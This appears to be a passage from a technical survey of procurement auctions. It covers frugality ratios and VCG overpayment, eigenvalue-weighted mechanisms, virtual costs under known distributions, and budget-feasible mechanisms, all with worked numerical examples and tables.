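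Karlin, Kempe and Tamir, in *Beyond VCG*, proposed a benchmark that exists whenever no agent is indispensable. They imagine a first-price auction, in which the buyer takes the team with the lowest total bid and pays its members what they bid. If $S$ is the team with the lowest true cost, the benchmark is the smallest total its members could bid under these conditions:

1. No member bids less than its cost.
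2. For any other team $T$ that could do the job, the members of $S$ who are not in $T$ bid no more in total than it would cost to replace them with the members of $T$ who are not in $S$.
3. For each member of $S$, there is a team without it for which condition 2 holds with equality, so the member would lose its place if it raised its bid.

In the four-city network, the middle link can bid 1 while the other two bid zero. No link can raise its bid without losing, so the benchmark is 1. Under VCG the buyer pays 3, because each link would still be chosen if it reported any cost up to 1.

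Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg (2018), in *Frugality Ratios And Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Vertex Cover*, criticised this benchmark because adding another possible team can raise it, although more competition ought to lower the fair price. The benchmark can also be too hard to compute. They suggest using the largest total that satisfies the conditions, which a linear program can find, instead of the smallest. In the four-city network, the two outer links can bid 1 each while the middle one bids zero, so the benchmark becomes 2. VCG's ratio at these costs then falls from 3 to 1.5, although the buyer pays the same amount.

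For paths, the two versions of the benchmark never differ by more than a factor of 2. In other problems they can differ by a factor nearly as large as the number of agents, so a frugality ratio is hard to interpret unless its benchmark is known. Karlin and colleagues also acknowledge that their benchmark is a natural guess, without rigorous proof, at the least a buyer could pay if the mechanism didn't have to be truthful.

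### Spanning trees, where VCG does not overpay

A buyer that wants to connect all the cities in a network needs a spanning tree, a set of links that joins every city without loops. In another of Cai's examples, the cheapest tree has three links that cost 1 each, and the remaining links cost 10, 11 and 12. The VCG payments to the three links in the tree are 10, 10 and 11. The total of 31 is still high compared with the tree's cost of 3, but it is below the 33 that the other three links would cost.

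In a tree, unlike a path, a single link can replace a missing one. VCG pays each owner the cost of the cheapest replacement for their link. Cai proves that if another tree shares no links with the cheapest tree, each link in the cheapest tree can be matched with a different link in the other tree that could replace it. The total payments therefore never exceed the cost of the other tree. When a link is missing from a path, the buyer may have to replace the whole path, and VCG counts the full cost of that replacement in the payment for every link.

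Karlin and colleagues proved that, under their benchmark, VCG has a frugality ratio of 1 exactly when the possible teams form a matroid and no agent is indispensable. In a matroid, for any two teams, each member found only in the first can be swapped for a different member of the second, and the team can still do the job. *The Price of Truth* (2003), using the older benchmark, had found that the ratio is 1 for a somewhat wider class.

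### Handicapping the longer path

A long path is expensive to buy because every owner on it needs a threshold payment, so a buyer can favour short paths even when they cost a little more. For two separate paths, Karlin and colleagues propose multiplying the cost of each path by the square root of its number of links and buying the path with the lower result. Raising a reported cost never helps an owner's path get chosen, so the rule is DSIC with threshold payments.

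In the network where a three-link path competes with a direct link, the buyer compares $\sqrt3$ times the cost of the longer path with the cost of the direct link. The table gives the total payment under both rules. The more expensive path costs 10 in every row, so the benchmark is 10.

| Costs of the three links | Cost of the direct link | VCG payment | Square-root payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 24.00 | 11.32 |
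| 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 30.00 | 17.32 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 10 | 12.00 | 15.59 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 17.32 |

The square-root rule lowers the worst payment from 30 to 17.32 but pays more than VCG in the last two rows. In the third row it also selects the direct link, which has a true cost of 10, when the long path would have cost 9.

The frugality ratio of this rule is $\sqrt{s_1 s_2}$, while VCG's is the larger of $s_1$ and $s_2$. If one path has 100 links and the other has one, VCG's ratio is 100 and this rule's is 10. If both have 100 links, the two rules are identical and the ratio is 100. Karlin and colleagues proved that every truthful mechanism has a ratio of at least $\sqrt{s_1 s_2}/\sqrt2$, and they conjectured that none has a ratio below $\sqrt{s_1 s_2}$. Chen, Elkind and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques* (2009) for all mechanisms that meet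 a mild technical condition on payments, which any practical rule would satisfy.

For a general network, the buyer first finds the two paths that share no link and have the lowest combined cost, and ignores all other links. If these paths meet at a city along the way, the buyer compares them stretch by stretch. For any network without an indispensable link, this mechanism's frugality ratio is at most $2\sqrt2$ times the best possible.

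A buyer may also have forecasts of the costs. *Mechanism Design with Predictions* (2022) gives a path auction that uses them and remains truthful even when they are wrong. The bound on its frugality ratio depends on the largest factor by which any forecast differs from the true cost.

### Vertex covers and the eigenvalue mechanism

The same balancing works for other kinds of teams. Suppose a buyer wants to monitor every link in a network and can monitor a link from the city at either end. The buyer must hire a vertex cover, a set of cities that includes at least one end of every link. If it leaves out a city, it must hire all of that city's neighbours.

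Suppose a central city is linked to four outer ones, and the buyer needs either the centre or all four outer cities. If the centre costs 10 and the others cost nothing, the buyer under VCG hires the outer cities and pays each of them 10, for a total of 40. Chen and colleagues find the right weight for each city from the network's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every pair of linked cities and a 0 for every other pair. Its largest eigenvalue is 2, and the corresponding eigenvector gives the centre a weight of 2 and each outer city a weight of 1. The buyer divides each city's reported cost by its weight and hires the cover with the lowest adjusted total.

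The centre's 10 now counts as 5, so each outer city receives 5 and the buyer pays 20. If one outer city costs 10 and all the other cities cost nothing, the buyer hires the centre and pays it 20, compared with 10 under VCG. The benchmark is 10 in both cases, so VCG pays four times the benchmark in the first case and exactly the benchmark in the second. With the eigenvector weights, the buyer pays twice the benchmark in both.

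In general, the frugality ratio of this mechanism is the largest eigenvalue, which is at most the largest number of links at any city. Chen and colleagues proved that no truthful mechanism meeting their technical condition does better in a network without triangles. Kempe, Salek and Moore (2018) adjust the matrix to handle triangles in *Frugal and Truthful Auctions for Vertex Covers, Flows, and Cuts*, and their frugality ratio is within a factor of 2 of the best possible in every network. They also announce a joint proof with Chen's group that removes the factor of 2. But their adjusted matrix can be very hard to compute. Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg have a faster auction that hires a cover costing at most twice the minimum and has a frugality ratio of at most twice the largest number of links at any city.

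Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a general method, called pruning and lifting:

1. **Pruning.** The buyer drops agents until little competition is left, but never so many that a remaining agent becomes indispensable. An agent the buyer has dropped can't get back in by raising its report, and an agent that survives can't change who else survives.
2. **Lifting.** The buyer draws a network of the remaining agents and links two of them if the job can't be done without both. It computes the eigenvector weights and divides each report by its agent's weight.
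3. **Selection and payment.** The buyer hires the team with the lowest adjusted total. Each member receives the lower of two thresholds, the highest report at which it would have survived the pruning and the highest at which it would then have been hired.

A surviving agent can't affect the weights, so in the last step it faces an ordinary threshold. An agent dropped when it reports its true cost could return only by reporting less, and would then be paid no more than its cost. The mechanism is therefore DSIC and ex-post IR. For two separate paths, the weights give the square-root rule.

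Chen and colleagues also apply the method to a buyer who wants $k$ paths that share no links, perhaps as insurance against failures. Their mechanism's frugality ratio is the largest eigenvalue divided by $k$, which matches their lower bound. Kempe and colleagues use similar pruning for a buyer who wants to cut every route between two cities.

The ratios apply when each link has its own owner. Kempe and colleagues cite a result by Iwasaki and others that the frugality ratio can grow exponentially when a path mechanism must also prevent agents from gaining by using false names.

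### Overpayment on the internet and in random networks

The worst cases need a cheap route with many owners and a much more expensive alternative. Feigenbaum and colleagues tested how common this is on the internet, where thousands of separately run networks carry one another's traffic. They took a snapshot of the routing graph, kept 5,773 networks that had no indispensable neighbours, and calculated the VCG payments as if each network's cost were 1. The average overpayment was 44% of cost, and the highest price for a network on any route was 9.

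That is far below the worst case, but the costs were invented and all equal. Real costs vary, and an unusually cheap route would earn its owners larger rents. Feigenbaum and colleagues attributed the low figure to competition, arguing that a high price would lead another firm to build a competing link.

*VCG Overpayment in Random Graphs* (Karger and Nikolova, 2004) shows that more links don't always reduce the overpayment. In its random networks, any two cities have a direct link with probability $p$, and every link costs 1. Once the network is dense enough that any two cities have at least two one-stop routes, the average overpayment is $p/(2-p)$ of the average cost of the cheapest route. This is 33% when half of the possible links exist and 100% when all of them do.

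The buyer's bill doesn't rise, however. If two cities have a direct link, it costs 1 and the next-best route costs 2, so the link's owner receives 2. If they don't, the buyer uses a one-stop route that costs 2, and its owners earn no rent because another route costs the same. The buyer pays 2 either way, so extra links lower only the true cost. In sparser networks, more links do reduce overpayment, which fell from 39% to 17% in a simulation with 100 cities when $p$ rose from 0.1 to 0.2.

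Random costs increased the overpayment. When every pair of cities had a link with a random cost, the overpayment kept growing with the size of the network. In simulated networks with a few very well-connected hubs, which are more like the internet, it stayed small even with random costs. Karger and Nikolova conclude that VCG prices on real networks would be reasonable. That may be right for average traffic, but it doesn't guarantee a reasonable price to a buyer who needs one particular route.

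### Paying the winners their bids

A buyer who gives up DSIC can pay each selected link its bid. In the opening example, the three owners could then ask for a total of just under 10, since the buyer would take the direct link at any higher price. VCG would pay 24 for the same links. In *First-Price Path Auctions*, Immorlica, Karger and colleagues consider bids that no individual or group can change so that every member gains more than some small amount. They proved that such bids always exist, and that with them the buyer never pays significantly more than under VCG and often pays much less.

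Even when no single owner can gain by changing its bid, the buyer can pay more than under VCG. Suppose one link costs 1, a rival link costs 6, and a third route has two links that cost 2 each. The owners on the third route both bid 6. Neither can win by lowering its own bid to its cost, because the route would still cost 8. The cheapest link can therefore charge almost 6, while under VCG the buyer would have paid 4, the true cost of the third route.

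The two owners have to cut their bids together to reach the lower price, and each may wait for the other to go first. Immorlica and colleagues propose small bonuses for low bids and a small chance of traffic for every link, which give losing owners a reason to bid close to their costs. The winners still have to guess their rivals' costs, and the three owners in the opening example must agree on how to divide the 7 they can ask for above their own costs. If each tries to take all of it, their bids will total 24 and the direct link will win, even though it costs more than three times as much as their path.

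*Willy Wonka Mechanisms* (2024) looks for procurement rules that keep the payment within a fixed multiple of the agents' actual costs, which no DSIC mechanism with ex-post IR can do. It therefore uses a weaker truthfulness requirement, under which a lie may benefit an agent in some cases but cannot improve the agent's best or worst possible outcome. It also requires that every agent be able to lose, since an agent sure to win could raise its reported cost without risk.

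## Lowest expected payment when cost distributions are known

A frugality ratio measures a mechanism's performance under worst-case costs. A buyer who has bought the same kind of work many times may know the distribution of costs, and can instead choose the mechanism with the lowest expected payment. The method comes from Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981), which finds the most profitable way to sell one object to bidders with private values. *Emergent Cooperation for Energy-efficient Connectivity via Wireless Power Transfer* (2024) points out that procurement is the same problem with costs treated as negative values.

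Suppose the buyer knows that an agent's cost lies between $\underline c$ and $\bar c$, with distribution function $F$ and density $f$. Costs are independent, so one agent's cost carries no information about another's. (Buyers can exploit correlated costs in other ways, which the section on weaker requirements covers.)

### Why the expected payment equals the expected virtual cost

Hold the other agents' reports fixed. An honest agent with cost $c$ receives $c\,x(c)$ plus the area under its workload curve from $c$ to $\bar c$. To average that area over the agent's possible costs, cut it into thin slices. The buyer pays for the slice at $z$, which has area $x(z)\,dz$, whenever the agent's cost is below $z$, and this happens with probability $F(z)$. The average area is therefore $\int F(z)\,x(z)\,dz$, and the average payment is

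$$\mathbb{E}[p] = \int_{\underline c}^{\bar c} c\,x(c)\,f(c)\,dc + \int_{\underline c}^{\bar c} F(c)\,x(c)\,dc = \int_{\underline c}^{\bar c} \Big[c + \frac{F(c)}{f(c)}\Big]\,x(c)\,f(c)\,dc.$$

The square bracket is the virtual cost, $\phi(c) = c + F(c)/f(c)$. Averaging over the other agents' costs and adding up all the agents gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \phi_i(c_i)\,x_i(c)\Big].$$

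For a given allocation, no other payments that meet both requirements are lower.

The right-hand side contains no payments, only the allocation. The buyer minimizes the average total virtual cost by picking the allocation with the lowest total virtual cost for every set of reports. A buyer who can do without the job buys only if the virtual cost is lower than what the job is worth.

The virtual cost is also the buyer's marginal cost of raising the probability of purchase. If the buyer offers a single agent a price $z$, the agent accepts with probability $F(z)$, and the buyer spends $z\,F(z)$ on average. A slightly higher offer also wins acceptance if the agent's cost is just above $z$, but it pays more to an agent with a lower cost, who would have accepted anyway. Expected spending therefore rises by $z + F(z)/f(z)$ per unit of added probability. *The Simple Economics of Approximately Optimal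 Auctions* (Alaei, Fu and colleagues, 2018) describes the seller's version, in which Myerson's virtual values are marginal revenues.

### Two sellers and a price cap

A job is worth 1 to the buyer, and each of two sellers has a cost uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Here $F(c) = c$ and $f(c) = 1$, so the virtual cost is $2c$. The seller with the lower cost also has the lower virtual cost, and the buyer should buy only if $2c \le 1$. The best mechanism is therefore a second-lowest-price auction with a price cap of 1/2. A seller who reports more than 1/2 can't win, and the winner receives its rival's report or 1/2, whichever is lower.

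The table compares this cap with no cap and with an intermediate cap. Total surplus is the value of the job minus its true cost, or zero if the buyer doesn't buy.

| Price cap | Chance that the buyer buys | Total surplus | Buyer keeps | Sellers keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2/3 | 8/9 | 0.642 | 0.395 | 0.247 |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 7/12 ≈ 0.583 | 5/12 ≈ 0.417 | 0.167 |

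The cap of 1/2 changes nothing when both costs are below 1/2. Half the time, one cost is below 1/2 and the other is above it. The cap then lowers the winner's average payment from 3/4 to 1/2, which raises the buyer's expected surplus by 1/8. A quarter of the time, both costs are above 1/2, so the buyer buys nothing and loses the surplus of 1/6 it would have had on average. This lowers its expected surplus by 1/24, so its net gain is 1/12. Total surplus falls by 1/12, so the sellers lose 1/6.

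The buyer thus gives up some worthwhile purchases to pay less for the others. Farhadi, Chli and Jennings (2021), in *Optimal Auction Design for the Gradual Procurement of Strategic Service Provider Agents*, note that a designer usually has to choose in advance between efficiency and the lowest payment. Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Procurement Design*, combines the two goals by weighting the buyer's payoff by $\gamma$ and total surplus by $1-\gamma$, which replaces the virtual cost with $c + \gamma F(c)/f(c)$. In the example, the cap becomes $1/(1+\gamma)$, and the middle row of the table is the case $\gamma = 1/2$.

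When sellers have the same cost distribution, the best cap does not depend on how many there are. In this example, a buyer facing one seller would also offer 1/2 and would keep 1/4 on average, while without a cap it would have to pay 1 and keep nothing. The benefit of the cap shrinks as sellers are added. With $n$ sellers, the cap raises the buyer's average gain by $1/\big((n+1)2^n\big)$, which is less than 0.0001 for ten sellers. With three sellers and no cap, the buyer keeps 1/2 on average, so attracting a third seller is worth more than setting the best cap for two.

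Virtual costs also help a buyer who must make final offers to sellers one at a time, as in a housing market. According to *Prophet Inequalities for Cost Minimization* (2022), such a buyer should set its prices using virtual costs instead of costs to pay as little as possible. In the example, it should offer the first seller 3/8 and, if that seller refuses, offer the second 1/2. It keeps 0.391 on average, more than in an auction without a cap and slightly less than in the best auction.

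### When the virtual cost falls as the cost rises

Minimising virtual cost works only if no agent's workload rises as its reported cost rises. This holds if each agent's virtual cost is non-decreasing in its cost, in which case the cost distribution is called regular. Uniform distributions are regular. A distribution can fail to be regular when it has a small chance of low costs and a large cluster of higher ones.

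Suppose a seller's cost is between 0 and 1 with probability 0.2 and between 1 and 2 with probability 0.8, and is uniform within each range. The virtual cost is $2c$ below 1 and $2c - 0.75$ above it, so it drops from 2 to 1.25 at a cost of 1. A seller with cost 0.95 has a virtual cost of 1.9, and one with cost 1.05 has 1.35. A buyer who minimised virtual cost would prefer the second seller, and the first would then gain by reporting 1.05.

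Myerson's remedy, now called ironing, is to treat all reports within a range alike. Here the buyer assigns every report between 0.75 and 1.125 a virtual cost of 1.5, which is the average virtual cost over that range and also the virtual cost at both ends. The buyer would like to favour higher-cost sellers within the range, but that would give sellers a reason to misreport, so the best it can do is treat them all the same. If two sellers both report costs in the range, the buyer tosses a coin to choose between them.

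The payment must account for the coin toss. If one seller reports 0.5 and its rival reports 1, the first seller would win for certain with any report up to 0.75 and with probability one half with a report between 0.75 and 1.125, so its area payment is $0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.375 = 0.9375$. If both reports are in that stretch, the winner of the toss receives 1.125. With these payments, a seller whose cost is 0.75 or more gains nothing by reporting below 0.75 to avoid the toss.

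Zhang shows that a buyer may also need to choose between sellers at random when a better product costs more to make and the buyer can't check its quality, because the lowest bidder tends to supply poor quality. In one example, two sellers have costs uniform between 0 and 1, and a product that costs $q$ to make is worth $1/(1.33 - q)$ to the buyer. The best mechanism chooses the lower-cost seller if either cost is below 0.346 and chooses at random if both are higher. The buyer's average gain, net of payment, is 0.448, compared with 0.413 in a second-lowest-price auction and 0.394 if it always chooses at random. Honest reporting remains a dominant strategy.

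### Unequal sellers

If sellers' costs have different distributions, the seller with the lowest virtual cost may not have the lowest cost. Let A's cost be uniform between 0 and 1 and B's uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, and suppose the buyer needs the job done whatever it costs. The virtual costs are $2c_A$ and $2c_B - 0.5$, so B wins whenever its cost is less than 0.25 above A's. If A's cost is 0.7 and B's is 0.8, the buyer hires B and pays it 0.95.

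In that case the buyer would have paid less, 0.8, if it had chosen the lower report. The buyer gains when A wins, because A must beat B by 0.25 and receives B's report minus 0.25. The work costs 0.021 more on average than under the efficient allocation, but the average payment falls from 0.896 to 0.859. Myerson found the corresponding rule for sellers, which discriminates against bidders who might have very high values, to discourage them from understating those values.

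Many governments give some suppliers a head start. The United States, for example, has added 50% to foreign bids when comparing offers for defence contracts. McAfee and McMillan's *Government procurement and international trade* uses Myerson's theorem to argue that such preferences cost less than they appear to, because treating all bids alike is the wrong benchmark. That holds only for preferences of about the right size. In the example, a head start of 0.5 for B would raise the average payment to 0.917, more than with no preference.

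### A buyer who must buy

A price cap works only if the buyer is prepared to walk away. If both sellers' costs are 0.6, a buyer who sticks to a cap of 1/2 forgoes a job worth 1. Sellers who expect the buyer to return with a better offer have little reason to accept the first one. Some buyers can't walk away at all, such as a city that must repair its bridge or a network that must carry its traffic.

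Such a buyer still minimises virtual cost, but only over allocations that complete the job. For example, a buyer who needs $w$ units from sellers with one unit each takes the $w$ sellers with the lowest virtual costs. *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data* (2012) proves this for sellers with the same regular distribution, in which case these are also the $w$ sellers with the lowest costs. For a single job and two or more such sellers, the second-lowest-price auction has the lowest expected payment of any mechanism that meets both requirements, and the buyer in the example pays 2/3 on average.

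Knowing the distribution helps more when the buyer needs a team. Suppose two separate paths have 100 links each, and every link's cost is uniform between 0 and 1. The two paths' total costs typically differ by about 3, and VCG pays each link on the cheaper path its own cost plus that difference. The buyer therefore pays about 370 for a path that costs about 48. If the buyer knows that no link can cost more than 1, it can choose the same path but cap each link's payment at 1, so it never pays more than 100.

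Elkind and colleagues derived the mechanism with the lowest expected payment for a buyer who must buy a path and knows the cost distributions. Their worst-case lower bound applies to it because it is DSIC, but it can pay much less than VCG on average. For several natural distributions, its payment exceeds the path's cost by at most a logarithmic factor, while VCG pays about $\sqrt n$ times the cost. They also found natural distributions for which even this mechanism overpays by a constant factor.

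### When the buyer has the wrong distribution

The proof that a scoring rule is truthful requires only that each score never falls as the report rises. Even if the buyer computes its scores from a wrong distribution, the workload curves still never rise, so their area payments make honesty a dominant strategy and cover every honest agent's cost. Myerson made the same point for sellers, whose payment formula does not contain the densities. The buyer only has to be right about the top of an agent's cost range, and only if the agent could still get work there, because the area payment stops at that point.

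A wrong distribution costs the buyer money. In the two-seller example, suppose the buyer believes that costs are uniform between 0 and 1, but they are really uniform between 0.5 and 1. Its cap of 1/2 rules out every seller, and it gets nothing. On average, it would have kept 1/6 without a cap and 0.208 with the right cap, 0.75. No seller loses money or gains by lying in any of these cases. Myerson, writing about auctions run by a seller, advised sellers to treat auction design like any other decision under uncertainty, with the usual "garbage-in, garbage-out" warning.

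### Payment savings in the STAR experiments

In simulations of language-model providers, Liu and colleagues measured the savings from virtual costs and the effect of assuming the wrong cost distributions. Their mechanism, STAR, assigns every task in a linked job, so it has no price cap and saves money only by choosing providers differently. They compared it with a version that minimises total reported cost and uses the same kind of area payment. Both versions account for the text that providers can reuse.

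Each provider's cost follows the distribution $F(c) = \big((c-\underline c)/(\bar c-\underline c)\big)^k$. It is uniform when $k$ is 1, while a smaller $k$ makes low costs more likely and a larger $k$ makes high costs more likely. The virtual cost is $(1+1/k)\,c - \underline c/k$. In the experiments, one provider has costs between 0.25 and 1.40 with $k = 0.2$, and another has costs between 0.35 and 1.10 with $k = 5$. If their costs are 0.40 and 0.90, their virtual costs are 1.15 and 1.01, so STAR ranks the second provider ahead of the first, even though its cost is more than twice as high. The first provider's cost is below 0.29 half the time, and a buyer who accepted a report of 0.40 would have to pay it at least 0.40 in those cases too.

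The main test used five providers and 24 layouts of linked tasks, in which one task feeds up to 100 others, up to 100 feed one, or both. It ran each layout with 50 sets of random costs for each of three profiles. The cost ranges stayed the same, and only the values of $k$ changed.

| Cost distributions | Payment saved by STAR | Layouts where the 95% interval was above zero |
|---|---|---|
| All uniform | 1.5% to 3.3% | 2 of 24 |
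| Mildly different shapes | 10.2% to 10.3% | 24 of 24 |
| Strongly different shapes | 22.0% to 31.5% | 24 of 24 |

Within each profile, 22 of the 24 layouts gave the same saving to two decimal places, so they are close to being one test repeated. The uncertainty within that test is also large, with a 95% interval of 23% to 41% for the strongly different shapes in a layout with 100 branches.

In a separate run with 200 sets of costs, Liu and colleagues split the payments into the cost of the work and the information rent. When the shapes differed strongly, the user paid \$1.84 on average under STAR and \$2.53 under the other version. The work cost \$1.45 under STAR instead of \$1.26, but the providers' rent fell from \$1.27 to \$0.39. As in the two-seller example, the user pays less by accepting a less efficient allocation.

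STAR saved little when the distributions were uniform. On four other workflows, modelled on creative writing, software engineering, web development and legal analysis, it saved between 0.4% and 1.4%, and the smallest saving was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For a user whose providers have similarly shaped distributions, minimising reported cost is almost as cheap and requires knowing only the top of each provider's cost range.

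To test how STAR performs when the assumed distributions are wrong, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of costs from the true distributions but ran STAR with values of $k$ that were off by up to 22%. When the distributions had strongly different shapes, STAR saved 30.0% with the right values and between 29.9% and 30.2% with the wrong ones. The wrong values didn't change the assignment of tasks in at least 96.9% of the draws. With uniform distributions, the saving fell from 0.8% with the right values to between 0.2% and 0.3% at the largest error, where it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

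These errors are small compared with the differences between providers, whose values of $k$ ranged from 0.2 to 5. STAR always had the correct cost ranges, and the experiments did not test cases where the user badly misjudged a provider's distribution, such as believing $k$ was 0.2 when it was 5.

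## Buying under a fixed budget

A buyer who must buy a path pays the sum of the thresholds, however large. A research group with a grant instead has a fixed budget $B$ and wants to get as much as possible for it. Singer (2010), in *Budget Feasible Mechanisms*, was the first to design mechanisms for such a buyer. These mechanisms must be DSIC and ex-post IR, and the total payments, not just the total costs, must be at most $B$ for every set of reports.

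Suppose the budget is 12 and four sellers, with costs of 2, 3, 5 and 6, offer items that are worth the same to the buyer. If the buyer knew these costs, it could buy from the first three sellers for 10. If it has to rely on reported costs and takes the three lowest, it must pay each winner its threshold of 6, or 18 in total. If it instead adds sellers, cheapest first, for as long as their reported costs fit within the budget, the thresholds are 5, 5 and 6, and the total of 16 is still over budget.

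Once the buyer has chosen a selection rule, incentive compatibility and individual rationality fix the least it can pay each winner, which is that winner's threshold. To stay within the budget, the buyer therefore needs a selection rule whose winners' thresholds never add up to more than $B$.

### The proportional-share rule

For items of equal value, Singer proposed the following rule:

1. Sort the reports from lowest to highest, $b_1 \le b_2 \le \dots$
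2. Find the largest $k$ for which $b_k \le B/k$.
3. Buy from the $k$ lowest bidders and pay each of them the smaller of $B/k$ and $b_{k+1}$ (or $B/k$ if there is no other seller).

In the example, an equal share of the budget is 12 for one seller, 6 for two, 4 for three and 3 for four. The second seller's report of 3 is below 6, but the third seller's 5 is above 4 and the fourth's 6 is above 3. The buyer therefore buys from the first two sellers and pays each 5, the smaller of 6 and the third report, spending 10 in total.

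The buyer stays within budget because it makes $k$ payments of at most $B/k$ each. Ex-post IR holds because no winner reports more than $b_k$, which is at most $B/k$ and at most $b_{k+1}$.

To show DSIC, we check that each winner's payment is its threshold. Suppose one winner raises its report and the others keep theirs. If the new report is at most $\min\{B/k, b_{k+1}\}$, the same $k$ sellers are still the lowest and still pass the test. If it is above $b_{k+1}$, at least $k$ other sellers report less, so the seller could win only in a group of more than $k$. No such group passed the test before, and raising a report cannot make one pass. If the new report is above $B/k$ but not above $b_{k+1}$, the seller is the most expensive of the $k$ lowest. The group of $k$ now fails the test, larger groups still fail, and smaller groups exclude this seller, so it loses.

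Singer notes that without the cap at $b_{k+1}$, a seller can gain by misreporting its cost. Suppose the second seller's cost is 4.5 instead of 3, and the buyer pays each winner 6. The seller with cost 5 could then report 4.4, take the second seller's place and make a profit of 1. With the cap, it would receive 4.5 and lose 0.5.

Singer also proved that the rule buys at least half as many items as a buyer who knew the costs could. Suppose that buyer could afford ten sellers. The fifth to the tenth cheapest are six sellers who together cost at most $B$, so the fifth costs at most $B/6$. This is less than $B/5$, so the rule buys from at least five sellers. The same argument works for any number of sellers. The rule's approximation ratio, the worst-case factor by which it falls short of the best result with known costs, is therefore 2.

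No deterministic mechanism does better. Suppose two sellers each have a cost of 7 and the budget is still 12. A mechanism that guarantees any fixed share of the best result must buy from one of them, say the first. If the first seller's cost were 1 instead, it would still win and would still have to be paid at least 7. That would leave at most 5 for the second seller, whose cost is 7, so the mechanism could buy only one item, although a buyer who knew the costs could buy both for 8.

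Singer's proportional-share rule buys at least as many items as any mechanism that treats sellers alike, whatever their names, and in which a winner who lowers its report never pushes out another winner. Singer showed that no winner in such a mechanism can have a cost above $B/k$, where $k$ is the number of winners. If one did, all the winners could lower their reports to the same number and still win. Each of them would then have a threshold above $B/k$, and the payments would exceed the budget.

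### Items of different value

When items differ in value, the buyer can rank sellers by value per unit of reported cost. Chen, Gravin and Lu (2010), in *On the Approximability of Budget Feasible Mechanisms*, analysed this version of the rule. The buyer goes down the list and accepts seller $k$ as long as

$$b_k \;\le\; B\cdot\frac{v_k}{v_1 + \dots + v_k},$$

where $v_i$ is the public value of seller $i$'s item. It stops at the first seller who fails the test. For equal values, this is the proportional-share test.

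Suppose A's item is worth 6 and costs 3, B's is worth 3 and costs 2, and C's is worth 4 and costs 4. With a budget of 12, A and B pass because their costs are below their budget shares of 12 and 4. C fails because its cost exceeds its share of 3.69. A could have reported a cost of up to 6, and B up to 3, before falling behind C in the ranking, so the buyer pays A 6 and B 3. The buyer gets items worth 9. If it had known the costs, it could have bought all three, worth 13.

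The payments stay within the budget because, as Chen, Gravin and Lu point out, a winner cannot change who else wins without dropping out itself. The winning set is therefore the same set $S$ at every report with which seller $i$ wins. The last winner on the list passed the test, so its report per unit of value is at most $B/v(S)$, and every other winner's is no higher. Seller $i$'s threshold is therefore at most $B\,v_i/v(S)$, and these bounds add up to $B$ across the winners.

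The rule can still do very badly. If the budget is 12, one item is worth 1 and costs 0.1, and another is worth 100 and costs 12, the first seller ranks higher and the second seller's share is 11.88. That is below the second seller's cost, so the buyer gets only the item worth 1. Taking the better of the rule's result and the single most valuable item would avoid this, but the owner of that item influences both sides of the comparison and could lose by reporting a lower cost.

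One fix is a lottery that sometimes buys only the most valuable item, for the whole budget, and otherwise runs the rule. For a deterministic mechanism, Chen, Gravin and Lu instead set aside the most valuable item and compute the best value the buyer could get from the other sellers, allowing fractions of items. If that is at most $1+\sqrt2$ times the value of the top item, the buyer takes the top item and pays $B$ for it. Otherwise the buyer runs the rule. The top seller's report doesn't affect the comparison, and a rival who lowers its report can only switch the outcome from buying the top item to running the rule, under which the rival might win. The approximation ratio is $2+\sqrt2 \approx 3.41$.

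### How much value the two requirements cost

For additive values, where a group of items is worth the sum of the items' individual values, *Optimal Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Additive Valuations* (2019) improved the approximation ratio to 3 for deterministic mechanisms and 2 for lotteries. Chen, Gravin and Lu had already proved that no universally truthful lottery does better than 2, and that no deterministic mechanism does better than $1+\sqrt2 \approx 2.41$. These lower bounds hold however much computing time the buyer has. It is not known whether a deterministic mechanism can achieve a ratio below 3.

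The argument that limits lotteries uses two items of equal value whose costs add up to exactly the budget, such as 3 and 9 or 7 and 5 with a budget of 12. A deterministic mechanism that always buys something when it can will buy both items for at most one such pair. Suppose it did so for both of these pairs. At costs 7 and 9, the buyer can afford only one item. If it buys the first, that seller's threshold is at least 7 when the second seller reports 9. The first seller must then receive at least 7 at costs 3 and 9, which leaves at most 5 for the second seller, whose cost is 9. If it buys the second, the same reasoning rules out buying both at 7 and 5. Whole-number costs allow 11 such pairs, so when the pair is drawn at random, a lottery over such mechanisms buys at most 12/11 items on average, out of a possible 2. With finer divisions of the budget, the average approaches 1.

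Those proofs rely on sellers whose costs are a large part of the budget. When every cost is negligible relative to the budget, the best ratio for additive values falls to $e/(e-1) \approx 1.58$, as Charalampopoulos, Fotakis and Tolias (2026) note in *Repeated Descent*. The proportional-share rule does not achieve this ratio. If the budget is 12 and 100 sellers have no cost while another 100 have a cost of 0.12, the rule buys 100 items at 0.12 each, but a buyer who knew the costs could buy all 200.

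Items often overlap in value. For example, two advertisers with the same audience are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. A value function is submodular if a seller never adds more value when the buyer already has more sellers. With such a function, a winner who changes its report may move down the list, which changes how much every later seller adds and so who else wins. Chen, Gravin and Lu handled this by using only half the budget in the test. They proved that no seller could then have won with a report above its share of the full budget, so the payments stay within the budget. Combined with a 40% chance of buying only the most valuable item, this gives a ratio of 7.91, compared with more than 100 for Singer's first mechanism. Jalaly and Tardos (2017), in *Simple and Efficient Budget Feasible Mechanisms for Monotone Submodular Valuations*, reduced the ratio to 5,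 and *Deterministic Budget-Feasible Clock Auctions* (2021) reduced it to 4.75 with a falling-price auction.

The table gives ratios that mechanisms have reached. For submodular values that never fall when the buyer adds a seller, Charalampopoulos and colleagues credit the 4.45 ratio to a 2023 mechanism by Han and others. The last two rows come from *Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Submodular Welfare Maximization in Procurement Auctions* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026). That paper's own mechanism reaches the deterministic ratio.

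| Buyer's values | Type of mechanism | Ratio reached | Proven lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Lottery | 2 | 2 |
| Additive | Deterministic | 3 | 2.41 |
| Submodular, never falling | Deterministic | 4.45 | 2.41 |
| Submodular, may fall | Lottery | 11.68 | 2 |
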